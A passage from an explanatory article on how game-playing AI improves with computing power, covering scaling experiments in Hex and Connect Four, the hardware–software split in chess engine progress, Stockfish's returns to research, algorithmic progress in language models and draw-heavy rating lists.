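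Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Each pair of snapshots for the same board played 1,024 games. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve during training, staying near random play, then rising, then levelling off. Jones calls the best rating available at each level of training compute the frontier. It was flat at first, then rose in a straight line by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and stopped at perfect play. There were no sudden jumps that might have marked a key insight.

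A formula fitted to the frontier on small boards also gave good forecasts for larger ones. Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

Jones noticed that a player with twice the training compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the time, and compared this with a game of pure luck. In that game, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player that draws *n* numbers against an opponent's *m* wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with compute in place of strength, and it gives exactly 400 rating points for each tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use computing power as they work, uses this slope as a reference. A steeper curve means that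 extra compute helps more than extra independent attempts would, and a shallower one means it helps less.

Jones speculated that Hex players might act as if each had a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the best strategy winning, but treated the model's resemblance to the results as a coincidence until someone tested other games. Under that model, a player with twice the compute would win two-thirds of the time. The measured slope of 500 rating points per tenfold increase in compute implies slightly more, about 70%.

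Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. The frontier was again a straight line that broke only near perfect play, but its slope was much lower. Strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55 in both games, or 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with a power of about 1.3 in Jones's data. Neumann and Gros don't know why, though the games differ, and Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while they changed only the width. The idea of drawing from a pool of strategies doesn't fit these results, because it predicts a power of 1 in every game.

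They also worked out how large a network to train with a given amount of compute. In Connect Four, strength grew as network size to the power 0.88 when each network had as much training as it could use, and as compute to the power 0.55 when the network was the best size for the compute available. Together, these results imply that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large. Training should also stop long before the network has finished improving, because by then a larger network would make better use of the compute. By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. That is a bold extrapolation from much simpler games and a different type of network, and a small network also takes less compute to run during play.

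### Trading training for play

Jones measured that advantage directly by varying how much each trained snapshot searched during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move. Strength also followed an S-shaped curve as playing compute increased. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training compute let a player keep the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the playing compute, down to the minimum of one position per move.

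Jones had expected a little extra playing compute to replace a lot of training compute, and was surprised that the exchange was so even. He reasoned that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's judgement across all the positions that could arise. But training is done once, while search is repeated at every move of every game, so the case for training gets stronger the more games a program will play.

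A larger network needs more compute for each step of search. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four players the same playing compute, larger networks did better only up to a certain size, because the largest could run very few steps of search. That size increased when the players had more compute.

### Where the line breaks

In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, the straight line ended at perfect play, where no further improvement was possible. It has ended earlier in other games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on checkers and on Oware, a game of the mancala family. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the peak was not the limit of possible strength.

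The proposed explanation is based on how often each position comes up in training. In most board games, the possible lines of play keep spreading out, so any particular late position is rare. In checkers and Oware, they converge on a comparatively small set of endings, which therefore come up often. The larger networks became more accurate on these endings but less accurate on the early positions that decide the game. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the evidence is a correlation across four games.

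*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, extends the method to single-player video games. The researchers trained players for Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. To get ratings without real opponents, they ran every player on the same 1,024 versions of the game and counted the higher score on each as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with each tenfold increase in training compute.

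Unlike most earlier work, this study tested its forecasts. Zheng and colleagues fitted the line over a hundredfold range of compute, then trained players beyond that range. With ten times more compute, the forecasts were within 45 points, too high in one game and too low in the other. With a hundred times more, both were about 80 points too high. That error is small for such a long extrapolation, but diminishing returns would also make the forecasts too high. Straight lines fitted to the raw scores did much worse, so the regularity depends partly on using ratings.

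In the game Craftax, the best network size also shrank for a while as training compute increased. The players first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. A smaller network was enough for this during that period. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not hold for every game.

Slopes between 220 and 246 have turned up in chess, Go, Connect Four, Pentago and two video games, but they are weak evidence of a universal constant because they measure different things. The chess and Go slopes include decades of better software. The video-game slopes depend on how much luck affects scores, because luck makes the better player win less often, which narrows the rating gaps. Neumann and Gros warn that tuning their training settings could change the exponents. The slope for Hex is also twice as large.

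### How flattening curves can form a straight line

The evidence supports a different curve for each way of adding computing power.

| What receives more computing power | Shape against the logarithm of compute | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Successive programs, chess and Go | Straight, with better software included | 242 and 246 |
| One chess program, during play | Flattening | 840 falling to 73 (Stockfish 8); 469 falling to 137 (Braun) |
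| One network, during training | S-shaped | No single value |
| The best network for each training budget | Straight until perfect play, with exceptions | About 220 to 500 |

Ratings can follow a straight line overall even when each system gains less and less from added computing power. In Jones's experiments, every network's rating eventually levelled off, but larger networks levelled off later and at higher ratings, so the best networks at each level of computing power formed a straight line. Something similar may have happened in chess. Each engine gains less and less from faster hardware, but programmers keep replacing it with one designed for the machines of its time, so the ratings of successive engines can still follow a straight line.

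That is only an analogy, because Jones could train larger networks by the same recipe, while chess programmers had to find new ideas, with no guarantee of finding them on schedule. Stockfish 8's gains from extra computing also began to flatten at fewer positions per move than those of the older Houdini 3. This suggests that newer engines don't always make better use of extra hardware, although the two experiments had different set-ups.

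The distinction matters most to someone who plans only to add computing power. The historical line implies a gain of 242 points for a tenfold increase, but Stockfish 8 gained only 73 from the last tenfold increase that Hippke tested, and its gains were still shrinking. Braun found the same limit in training. Continuing the run was likely to add only tens of points, and the network was still roughly 400 points short of the highest published rating for Stockfish 13. Braun expects that closing the gap would take a different training setup, perhaps with a much larger network or deeper search during self-play.

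## Dividing the gains between hardware and software

Published estimates of software's share of the progress in computer chess range from about a third to 70%. These estimates are mostly consistent on the facts but measure different things. A rating depends on software and computing power together, and a new program may gain more than an old one from a faster machine. In that case, part of the improvement exists only because both changed, and there is no neutral way to credit it to either.

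*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Paul Christiano, 2021) divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. It proposes an experiment to measure the third part, and Christiano offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran it well. He wanted to know how much AI might improve if developers put far more research into software, and counting gains that depend on bigger computers would make that estimate too high.

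The experiment needs an old engine and a new one, each among the best of its time, and a typical computer from each period. One match measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat the old engine running on the old computer. The result reflects pure improvement at the task the old engine's programmers were working on, but understates it if nobody has since tried to play well on slow machines. The other match measures how much computing power the old engine needs to beat the new engine running on the new computer, which adds the effect of adaptation. Christiano expected most measures of software progress to fall between the two results, depending on the machine used for the test.

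### Fifteen years of Crafty

Bob Hyatt, a veteran chess programmer, had already tested two versions of his own engine, Crafty. He ran his 1995 version and his best version at the time of the test on the same hardware against the same opponents, with 60,000 games for each. The newer version came out 360 points higher. Hyatt posted the results on the TalkChess forum as "bob", under the title *Final results*. VandeWettering (2014) dates the post to 2010 in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*

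To estimate the effect of hardware, he compared a 90 MHz Pentium, on which an old version of Crafty examined 20,000 positions a second, with a six-core Intel i7, on which it examined 30 million. Processors that share a search duplicate some of the work, so he counted the six cores as 4.5. That made the new machine a little over 1,000 times faster, or about ten doublings. The old version lost 76 points when he halved its thinking time and another 88 when he halved it again. He took 80 points per doubling as typical, which put ten doublings at 800 points, and concluded that hardware had contributed about two thirds of the gain and software about a third.

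The weakest step is extrapolating from two measured halvings to ten. Hyatt didn't fully trust either the 360 points for software or the 800 for hardware, but he expected their ratio to hold. Another forum member objected that the original question was about chess programs in general, and Crafty was no longer one of the best. Two versions of Crafty finished third and fourth in a 1996 championship for microcomputers, but by 2010 it was about 300 points behind Rybka on the rating lists. Hyatt thought the true gap was nearer 200. Adding 200 to 300 points to the software gain raises software's share of the total to 41–45%. If a doubling is worth only 60 points, another common rule of thumb, hardware's contribution falls to 600 points, making the two contributions about equal.

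In a second post, *hardware doubling number for Crafty*, Hyatt also halved the new version's time. The new version lost almost 100 points, compared with 76 for the old one. He thought this was probably because of pruning. The new version effectively searches about two moves in each position, so doubling its speed gives it a whole extra ply, while the old version searches about five and gains less than half a ply.

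This difference makes the split depend on which improvement comes first. Suppose each halving of speed, down to 1995 hardware, lowers the new version's rating by 100 points and the old version's by 80. Over ten halvings, the new version's lead shrinks from 360 points to 160. The table shows the ratings relative to the old version on the old hardware.

| | 1995 hardware | 2010 hardware |
|---|---|---|
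| 1995 version | 0 | 800 |
| 2010 version | 160 | 1,160 |

Upgrading the hardware first credits 800 points to hardware and 360, or 31% of the total, to software. Upgrading the software first credits only 160 points, or 14%, to software and 1,000 to hardware. The 200-point difference is the part Christiano attributes to software adapted to bigger computers. These numbers extrapolate very far from one measured halving, so they only illustrate the accounting.

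Grace also compared engines on equal hardware. On CCRL's 2013 list, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than Rybka 4.1 and 256 points weaker than Komodo, the top engine with the same number of processors. The gap between Rybka 1.1 and Komodo amounts to about 37 points a year from software alone, but nearly all of it came in the 2008 jump, so the rate may not apply to other periods. Grace found the noisy evidence consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress in chess over four decades, and reached a similar conclusion for Go.

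Grace's survey covered six fields: game playing, logical satisfiability problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Software gains in these fields were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, so software accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total. Hyatt's original figures fall just below this range, and the figures adjusted for Crafty's decline fall inside it. Grace warns that the estimates may be too high for software in general, because people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast, and skills that are easy to measure may improve faster than others.

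### Slowing down a new engine

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke limited how many positions the modern engine Stockfish 8 could search and matched each limit to an older computer. He concluded that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory.

A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough computing power for some achievement but nobody has written the software. Hippke estimated the overhang in chess at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. It was smaller on older 386 processors, because no program can do much on a very slow machine. Lc0, which relies on a large neural network, performed worse on slow hardware. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed half as much computing power for the same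 rating.

Hippke repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time using speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish on old processors. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 1997 home computer, about nine years before the engines of the day did. His measurements seem to support an even earlier date. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, Stockfish 8 examined 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move of his reference games. In his results, that many positions corresponds to a rating of about 2980. However, he allows that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few. He also notes that programmers could probably improve Stockfish's performance on an old machine by adapting it to the hardware.

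### Speeding up an old engine

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke also found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play at the same strength. Good desktop processors became only about eight times faster at running Stockfish in those years. Software's gain was therefore worth five doublings of computing power and hardware's three, so software's share was just over 60%, in the middle of the 50 to 70% that Hippke calculated from rating points. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that longer games would give similar results.

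Before the experiment, Hippke guessed in the discussion under Christiano's post that software accounted for 70% of the gains. He compared 700 rating points from eight years of Stockfish development with 375 points from a 400-fold increase in computing power. But at his own figure of 70 points per doubling of computing power, a 400-fold increase is worth about 600 points, which would reduce the software share to 54%. He later measured an increase in computing power of only eightfold. The results of such rough calculations vary widely with the hardware assumed.

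Some improvements are hard to classify as either hardware or software. Databases of solved endings now fill 140 terabytes and add about 50 rating points, according to Hippke. An engine that consults them uses the results of an enormous earlier calculation, so the databases could count as software, storage or computing power. Christiano preferred to exclude anything that would have been too expensive to prepare in the old engine's time.

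Neural networks, including the one in Stockfish 13, pose the same problem on a larger scale. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, running on a single processor core with one playout per move, can hold a rank of 5 dan on a Go server. Older engines couldn't reach that rank even on large clusters. By the usual test this is an immense gain from software, but the commenter credited hardware, because the search methods were old and only modern chips had made training the network practical. Christiano replied that he had seen no evidence that research on neural networks is unrelated to other software research, and still thought returns in one were a guide to returns in the other.

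### Winning in 1995 and winning in 2015

Using Hippke's results, Christiano eventually made a comparison close to the one he had asked for, between Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8, which he chose because it has no neural network. He concluded that a team with modern software could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing power, and that a team with modern hardware could have spent far more than 1,000 times less. Measured in doublings, software accounts for at most 36% of the combined gain. But software looks far more important if the goal is to reach the playing strength of 2015, because no practical amount of computing power would get the old software there.

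Both results follow from each engine's gains shrinking as it gets more computing power. On a graph of rating against the logarithm of computing power, the new engine's curve is higher and levels off later. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how much computing power the new engine saves at a given rating. Where both curves are steep, the saving is moderate. As the old engine's curve levels off, the saving grows rapidly, because the old engine needs more and more computing power for each extra point. Above the highest rating the old engine can reach, the saving has no finite value.

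| Engines | Years apart | Measure | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty 10.18 and 23.4 | 15 | Rating points gained | 360 | About 800 |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | 8 | Compute needed to match the new engine, and speedup available | 32 times | 8 times |
| Fritz and Stockfish 8 | About 20 | Saving at the strength of 1995 | 50 times | Over 1,000 times |

Hardware also improved at different rates in the periods studied. Hyatt's thousandfold speedup over 15 years is about 58% a year, while Hippke's eightfold speedup over eight years is 30% a year. Even if programmers had improved their engines at a constant rate, software's share would have been larger in the later period. Thompson and colleagues' regression isn't comparable with any of these results, because its slope for computing power includes the effect of software improvements.

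Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between a new engine and a new computer today should measure both at today's playing strength. The 50-fold reduction in computing power is more relevant to Christiano's question about a surge in software research. It implies that a team with twenty years of extra progress in chess programming could have matched the leader of 1995 with a fiftieth as much computing power. That advantage is large but much smaller than comparisons at modern strength suggest.

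### Returns to research effort

None of these experiments takes account of how much work the software improvements required. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI tried to estimate this for Stockfish. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

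growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, which doubles when an engine needs half as much computing power to play equally well. *I* is the amount of research, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The exponent *λ* measures how much faster progress becomes when more research happens at once, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

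The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research effort. If research grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast. This is because the growth rate of *A* stays constant only if the rise in *I*^*λ* exactly offsets the fall in *A*^(−*β*), which requires *β* times the growth rate of *A* to equal *λ* times the growth rate of *I*.

People interested in automated AI research care about whether *r* is above 1. Suppose AI programs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research they do. Then *I* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). As the software improves, growth slows down if *r* is below 1 and speeds up if *r* is above 1, and many writers call the second case a software intelligence explosion.

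Stockfish offers unusually good data for estimating *r*. Its developers test changes on Fishtest, which spreads test games over many computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research by the number of tests completed per day. To estimate efficiency, they took 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and converted the rating gains into equivalent reductions in computing power, at about 99 points per doubling of computing power. They estimated *β* at 0.476, *λ* at 0.392 and *r* at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value of *r*, doubling research eventually makes the software about 1.8 times as efficient.

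A simpler method is to divide the annual growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency, 55%, by that of the number of tests, 23%. This gives 2.4, a very different answer. But the method is valid only once both are growing steadily, and Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish as an example of how misleading it can be otherwise.

The estimate by Erdil and colleagues also has weaknesses. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when it began using a neural network, and they had to choose a statistical model that allows for such jumps. Progress may also lead to more tests, as well as result from them, if people contribute more when a project looks promising. The number of tests leaves out programmers' time and relevant research outside the project. They found statistically significant evidence that more testing speeds up progress, but describe it as weaker than they would like.

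Hippke's experiment tests the conversion from rating points to efficiency. At 99 points per doubling, the 631 points that Stockfish gained between versions 3 and 13 in its developers' tests would mean an 82-fold improvement in efficiency, but Hippke measured a 32-fold one. If the conversion overstates progress by the same proportion throughout, *r* falls by about a fifth, to 0.65.

Erdil and colleagues also made estimates for four other kinds of software, with central values of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers. All four are higher than the value for chess, but each depends on a single figure for long-run progress and on a count of people publishing papers. The chess estimate uses the best data, though chess may not be the most representative field.

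### The chess estimate in debates about automated research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Erdil and colleagues as evidence that software progress does not accelerate while the amount of research stays fixed. For progress to accelerate, a 1% increase in efficiency must raise the amount of new improvement by more than 1%. The chess estimates imply an increase of only 0.52% (1 − 0.476). If research grew in proportion to efficiency, that would add another 0.39%, for a total of 0.92%. This is still just below the threshold, the same result as an *r* slightly below 1.

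Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong this feedback is in current AI research. They calculate that each one-point gain on a capability index, a single score based on many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it is rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the chess estimate beside several others, and only the chess estimate has a central value below 1. Its standard error is 0.15, which gives a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.12, so the value for chess could also be above the threshold of 1. Tadepalli's own estimate for AI efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both a value above the threshold and AI taking over new research tasks fast enough that the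 tasks left to humans don't limit overall progress. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

The chess estimate is only loosely relevant to these models. Fishtest measures the supply of test games, while automated researchers would mainly supply ideas and code. A test game can also finish in a minute, while testing an idea in AI may require training a large model. The chess estimate could therefore be too optimistic, because chess experiments take so little time and compute, or too pessimistic, because more testing without more ideas soon stops helping.

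*λ* may matter as much as *r*. When *λ* is 0.39, doubling the number of tests makes Stockfish improve only about 31% faster. Phil Trammell discusses a similar limit in AI in a July 2026 report, included in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject. Trammell argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide up their work and combine the results.

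### Software progress in language models

The same difficulty arises for language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, except that researchers compare training compute instead of playing compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, analysed 230 models and estimated that better methods had cut the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

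In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind this figure. They trained small models with one component changed at a time and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same performance. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings, because the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements outside these experiments, such as better training data, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

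Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, a network design common before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much training compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated these results to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements by a factor of 2.6.

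These multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the Transformer and the new rule, both of which give larger gains as training compute grows. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about a fifth of all progress. The new result depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments, the largest of which used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 2023 model. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the estimate of 352 considerably, and LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning.

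If these estimates are roughly right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from applying a few old ones with more compute. Measured progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models with the same recent design but growing training budgets. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Similarly, the new version of Crafty had a larger lead over the old one on faster machines, so a tester with faster computers would have reported more software progress from the same two programs.

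*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress in the leading models to computing power. Their training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by the whole field made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Measured in doublings, the shared improvements account for about a fifth of the combined gain. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Much of the software progress may therefore consist of methods that companies keep to themselves.

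Ho reviewed the evidence again for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is much faster than the roughly 2.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found, partly because Ho included the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. At tenfold a year, the best methods would become a million times more efficient in six years. Ho doubted that changes in network design could explain so much, and thought most of the gain might come from better training data, including text generated by other models.

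These findings affect the estimates of *r* for AI in opposite ways. Many of those estimates are based on efficiency improving only threefold a year, so a faster rate would raise them. But if much of the improvement came from larger training budgets, the estimates are too high, because they include gains that researchers couldn't have produced on a fixed stock of computers. Ho came to think that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that only help at larger scales.

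## How long the gains lasted and what could end them

From the mid-1980s to about 2020, the best chess engines on home computers gained around 50 rating points a year. The gains continued through the second half of that period, while processors gained more cores instead of higher speeds, volunteers overtook commercial programmers, and neural networks replaced hand-written evaluation. The gains have since shrunk on most rating lists. Some of that slowdown is real, but top engines also draw so many games that the differences between them have become hard to measure.

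### New methods after 2005

Extra cores helped engines less than extra speed would have. Regan's draft essay *The New Chess World Champion*, from about the start of 2015, estimates that chess programs gained only 60 to 65% from each doubling of cores. Doubling the speed was once thought to add 50 rating points, but by then it added closer to 30, so on these figures doubling the cores added about 20. Multi-core processors kept ratings rising, but with a smaller gain from each doubling. They helped cause a jump only on the SSDF list, which moved to four-core machines in a single step in 2008.

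Open-source engines, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are harder to credit with a change in the rate of improvement. The open-source engine Stockfish dates from 2008. Ratings on the SSDF list rose fastest between 2005 and 2010, when the commercial program Rybka led, and slowest in the next five years, while Stockfish was overtaking its commercial rivals. Since then, the clearest change has been in the number of strong engines. On the CEGT list that Werner (2026) posted in March, the 4th entry had 3612 points and the 128th had 3506, a gap equal to about two years' progress at the old rate.

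In 2013 Stockfish's developers began using Fishtest to test proposed changes automatically on volunteers' computers. Most useful changes improve play only slightly, so detecting them takes many games. Even 50,000 games leave a margin of error of about 2 points either way. According to the release notes for Stockfish 11, Fishtest peaked at 17,466 cores and 25,600 games a minute after one volunteer connected a whole data centre. At that rate, a 50,000-game test takes about two minutes. Stockfish gained 47 points a year on CCRL's list between 2013 and 2021. The earlier trend on the SSDF list was about as fast, but it included gains from faster hardware, which CCRL tries to exclude. Automated testing therefore probably sped up software progress, although ratings kept rising at about the same rate as before.

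AlphaZero's apparent jump in chess strength put it only a year or two ahead of Stockfish, even if its match result is taken at face value. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Stockfish 11, released about two years later, was 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 by its developers' own measurements. AlphaZero never joined a public rating list, and the top rating on the SSDF list rose by an ordinary 54 points a year between 2016 and 2019.

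Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, on the same principles. It won a season of TCEC in 2019. Stockfish won the next season, beating AllieStein, a neural-network engine related to Leela, in the final. Lichess reported that Stockfish beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the 2025 final, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points. Stockfish's developers trained version 14's network partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and by version 19 they were using hundreds of billions.

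Stockfish's rating jumped when it adopted NNUE, a small neural network. Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, almost a year before the result was known, the shogi programmer Motohiro Isozaki predicted that the network could add around 100 points to Stockfish. In August 2020 a test of 49,862 games, posted in the forum thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, put the new version 130 points ahead of Stockfish 11. Some of that gain came from other improvements. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop Rybka and Komodo, reported in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that in his own test the gain over the last version without a network was under 100 points.

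A gain of that size equals up to two years of progress at the old rate, yet it hardly shows in the yearly record. The SSDF leader gained only 44 points in 2020. When Schröder (2021) posted a graph of the best engines' ratings in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, another forum member found it "very weird" that the jump was missing. One likely reason is that Leela had already brought neural networks to the top of the lists, so NNUE mostly helped Stockfish catch up with Leela and then pass it.

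### The line in 2026

Stockfish's developers put its progress at about 80 points a year over the five years to 2021. The announcements of Stockfish 15 through 19 give gains of 36, 50, 46, 46 and 44 points, most of them stated as "up to". These gains total 222 points between July 2021 and September 2026, or about 43 a year. Matches between versions of one engine inflate both figures, but the rate has roughly halved.

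Two independent testers found smaller gains. Pohl (2026) plays each version against Stockfish 19 in 3,000 games, with 30 minutes a side and one processor thread. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's test, matched seven releases and one modified version against one another in February.

| Step | Stockfish's developers | Pohl | SCCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 to 17 | Up to 46 | 35 | 25 |
| Stockfish 17 to 18 | Up to 46 | 29 | 3 |
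| Stockfish 18 to 19 | Up to 44 | 30 | Not tested |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 9 points in Pohl's test and 5 in SCCT's, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between 29 and 3 points. Pohl uses openings that favour White, while SCCT uses strong, roughly balanced ones. In Pohl's test, Stockfish gained 30 points a year between June 2023 and September 2026, and another 15 in the next eleven weeks. Anyone with only SCCT's figures would conclude that progress had stopped in late 2024.

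A rating curve like SCCT's can flatten because the inputs to progress stop growing, because play approaches perfection, or because the test can no longer distinguish between strong engines. If inputs have stopped growing, more investment should restore the gains, but it can't if play is already near perfect. If the test is the problem, the engines are still improving and testers need a better test.

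The SSDF list plateaued partly because it kept the same main processor from 2017. Hardware also affects the comparison with earlier decades, because SSDF's old rate of 50 points a year included gains from faster machines, while Pohl keeps the hardware fixed. His rate of 30 points a year is better compared with the 47 a year that Stockfish gained on CCRL's list up to 2021, which suggests a slowdown of about a third.

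The developers have no obvious shortage of resources. Their training data has grown enormously, and John Kominek, a member of the TalkChess forum, points out in *The future of computer chess* (2025) that they use what is effectively a supercomputer to build an engine for laptops and phones. He doubts that anyone could fully separate the contributions of hardware and software to the result. The gains would probably slow if the volunteers withdrew their machines, but they haven't done so.

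### Why near-perfect players draw

Nearly everyone who studies chess believes that the starting position is a draw with best play, although nobody has proved it. If so, a player can lose only by making a mistake that turns a drawn position into a lost one. As engines make fewer such mistakes, more of their games contain none and end in draws.

To see how this affects ratings, suppose each engine plays 60 moves in a game, the first to make a decisive mistake loses, and the stronger engine makes half as many mistakes as the weaker one.

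| Weaker engine's mistakes | Stronger engine's mistakes | Draws | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 moves | 1 in 200 moves | 41% | 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 moves | 1 in 2,000 moves | 91% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 moves | 1 in 20,000 moves | 99% | 1 |

Halving mistakes may be equally hard in every row, but the rating gain falls from 70 points to 1. An engine that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves could gain only about 20 more points by becoming perfect. This ceiling exists because games are short. Earlier in the same discussion, Kominek imagines games a million moves long. At least one engine would then make a mistake in every game, the engine with half the error rate would win two thirds of the games, and each halving of the error rate would add 120 points.

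Real results show the same trend. In SCCT's test, Stockfish 12 drew 54% of its games and Stockfish 16 drew 78%. In the TCEC final that Regan describes, 53 of 64 games ended in draws, and White won the other 11. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days about a move, nearly every game between the best players now ends in a draw.

The method of calculating ratings can hide progress too. Ordo, which TCEC uses, applies the standard Elo formula. BayesElo uses a separate model of how often games are drawn and gives smaller gaps when draws are common. In the discussion of Schröder's graph, Kaufman said this had once shrunk gaps by perhaps 10% but might now be cutting the gains of new top versions in half. CCRL was using BayesElo at the time. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks reported a gap of 950 points on CCRL's list between Stockfish 17 and an amateur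 champion of 2006. Another member replied that the gap was over 1,100 points on the list from CEGT, which uses Ordo. The lists also differ in their opponents and conditions, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

Kaufman also found an error in the opposite direction. He tested engines rated from about 2000 up to the newest versions against Leela, and the gaps between them shrank to about two thirds of their size on the usual lists. The cause is probably the same one that inflates gains in matches between versions of one engine. He concluded that the progress was real but overstated. A list can therefore exaggerate the gains of earlier decades while understating recent ones, which makes a steady trend appear to be slowing.

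### Restoring decisive games

Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting games from openings in which White has a large advantage, close to the border between a draw and a win. To keep the test fair, the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours between games. From a balanced position, two strong engines usually draw both games. From a borderline one, the better engine may win as White and then hold the draw as Black, so it wins the pair. If White's advantage is too large, White wins both games, so each engine gets one win and the pair is tied.

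Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings for their release tests in 2023 because so few games had a winner. The new openings widen the rating gaps between versions, which makes it harder to compare recent gains with earlier ones. The slowdown since 2021 may therefore be larger than the measured fall from 80 rating points a year to 43.

Unbalanced openings reduce the problem but don't remove it. In Pohl's 39,000 games, 63.4% still ended in draws, and Black won only 41. If Black can never win, an engine can at best win every game as White and draw every game as Black, for a score of 75%. It could then lead another engine of roughly its own class by at most about 190 rating points in a direct match.

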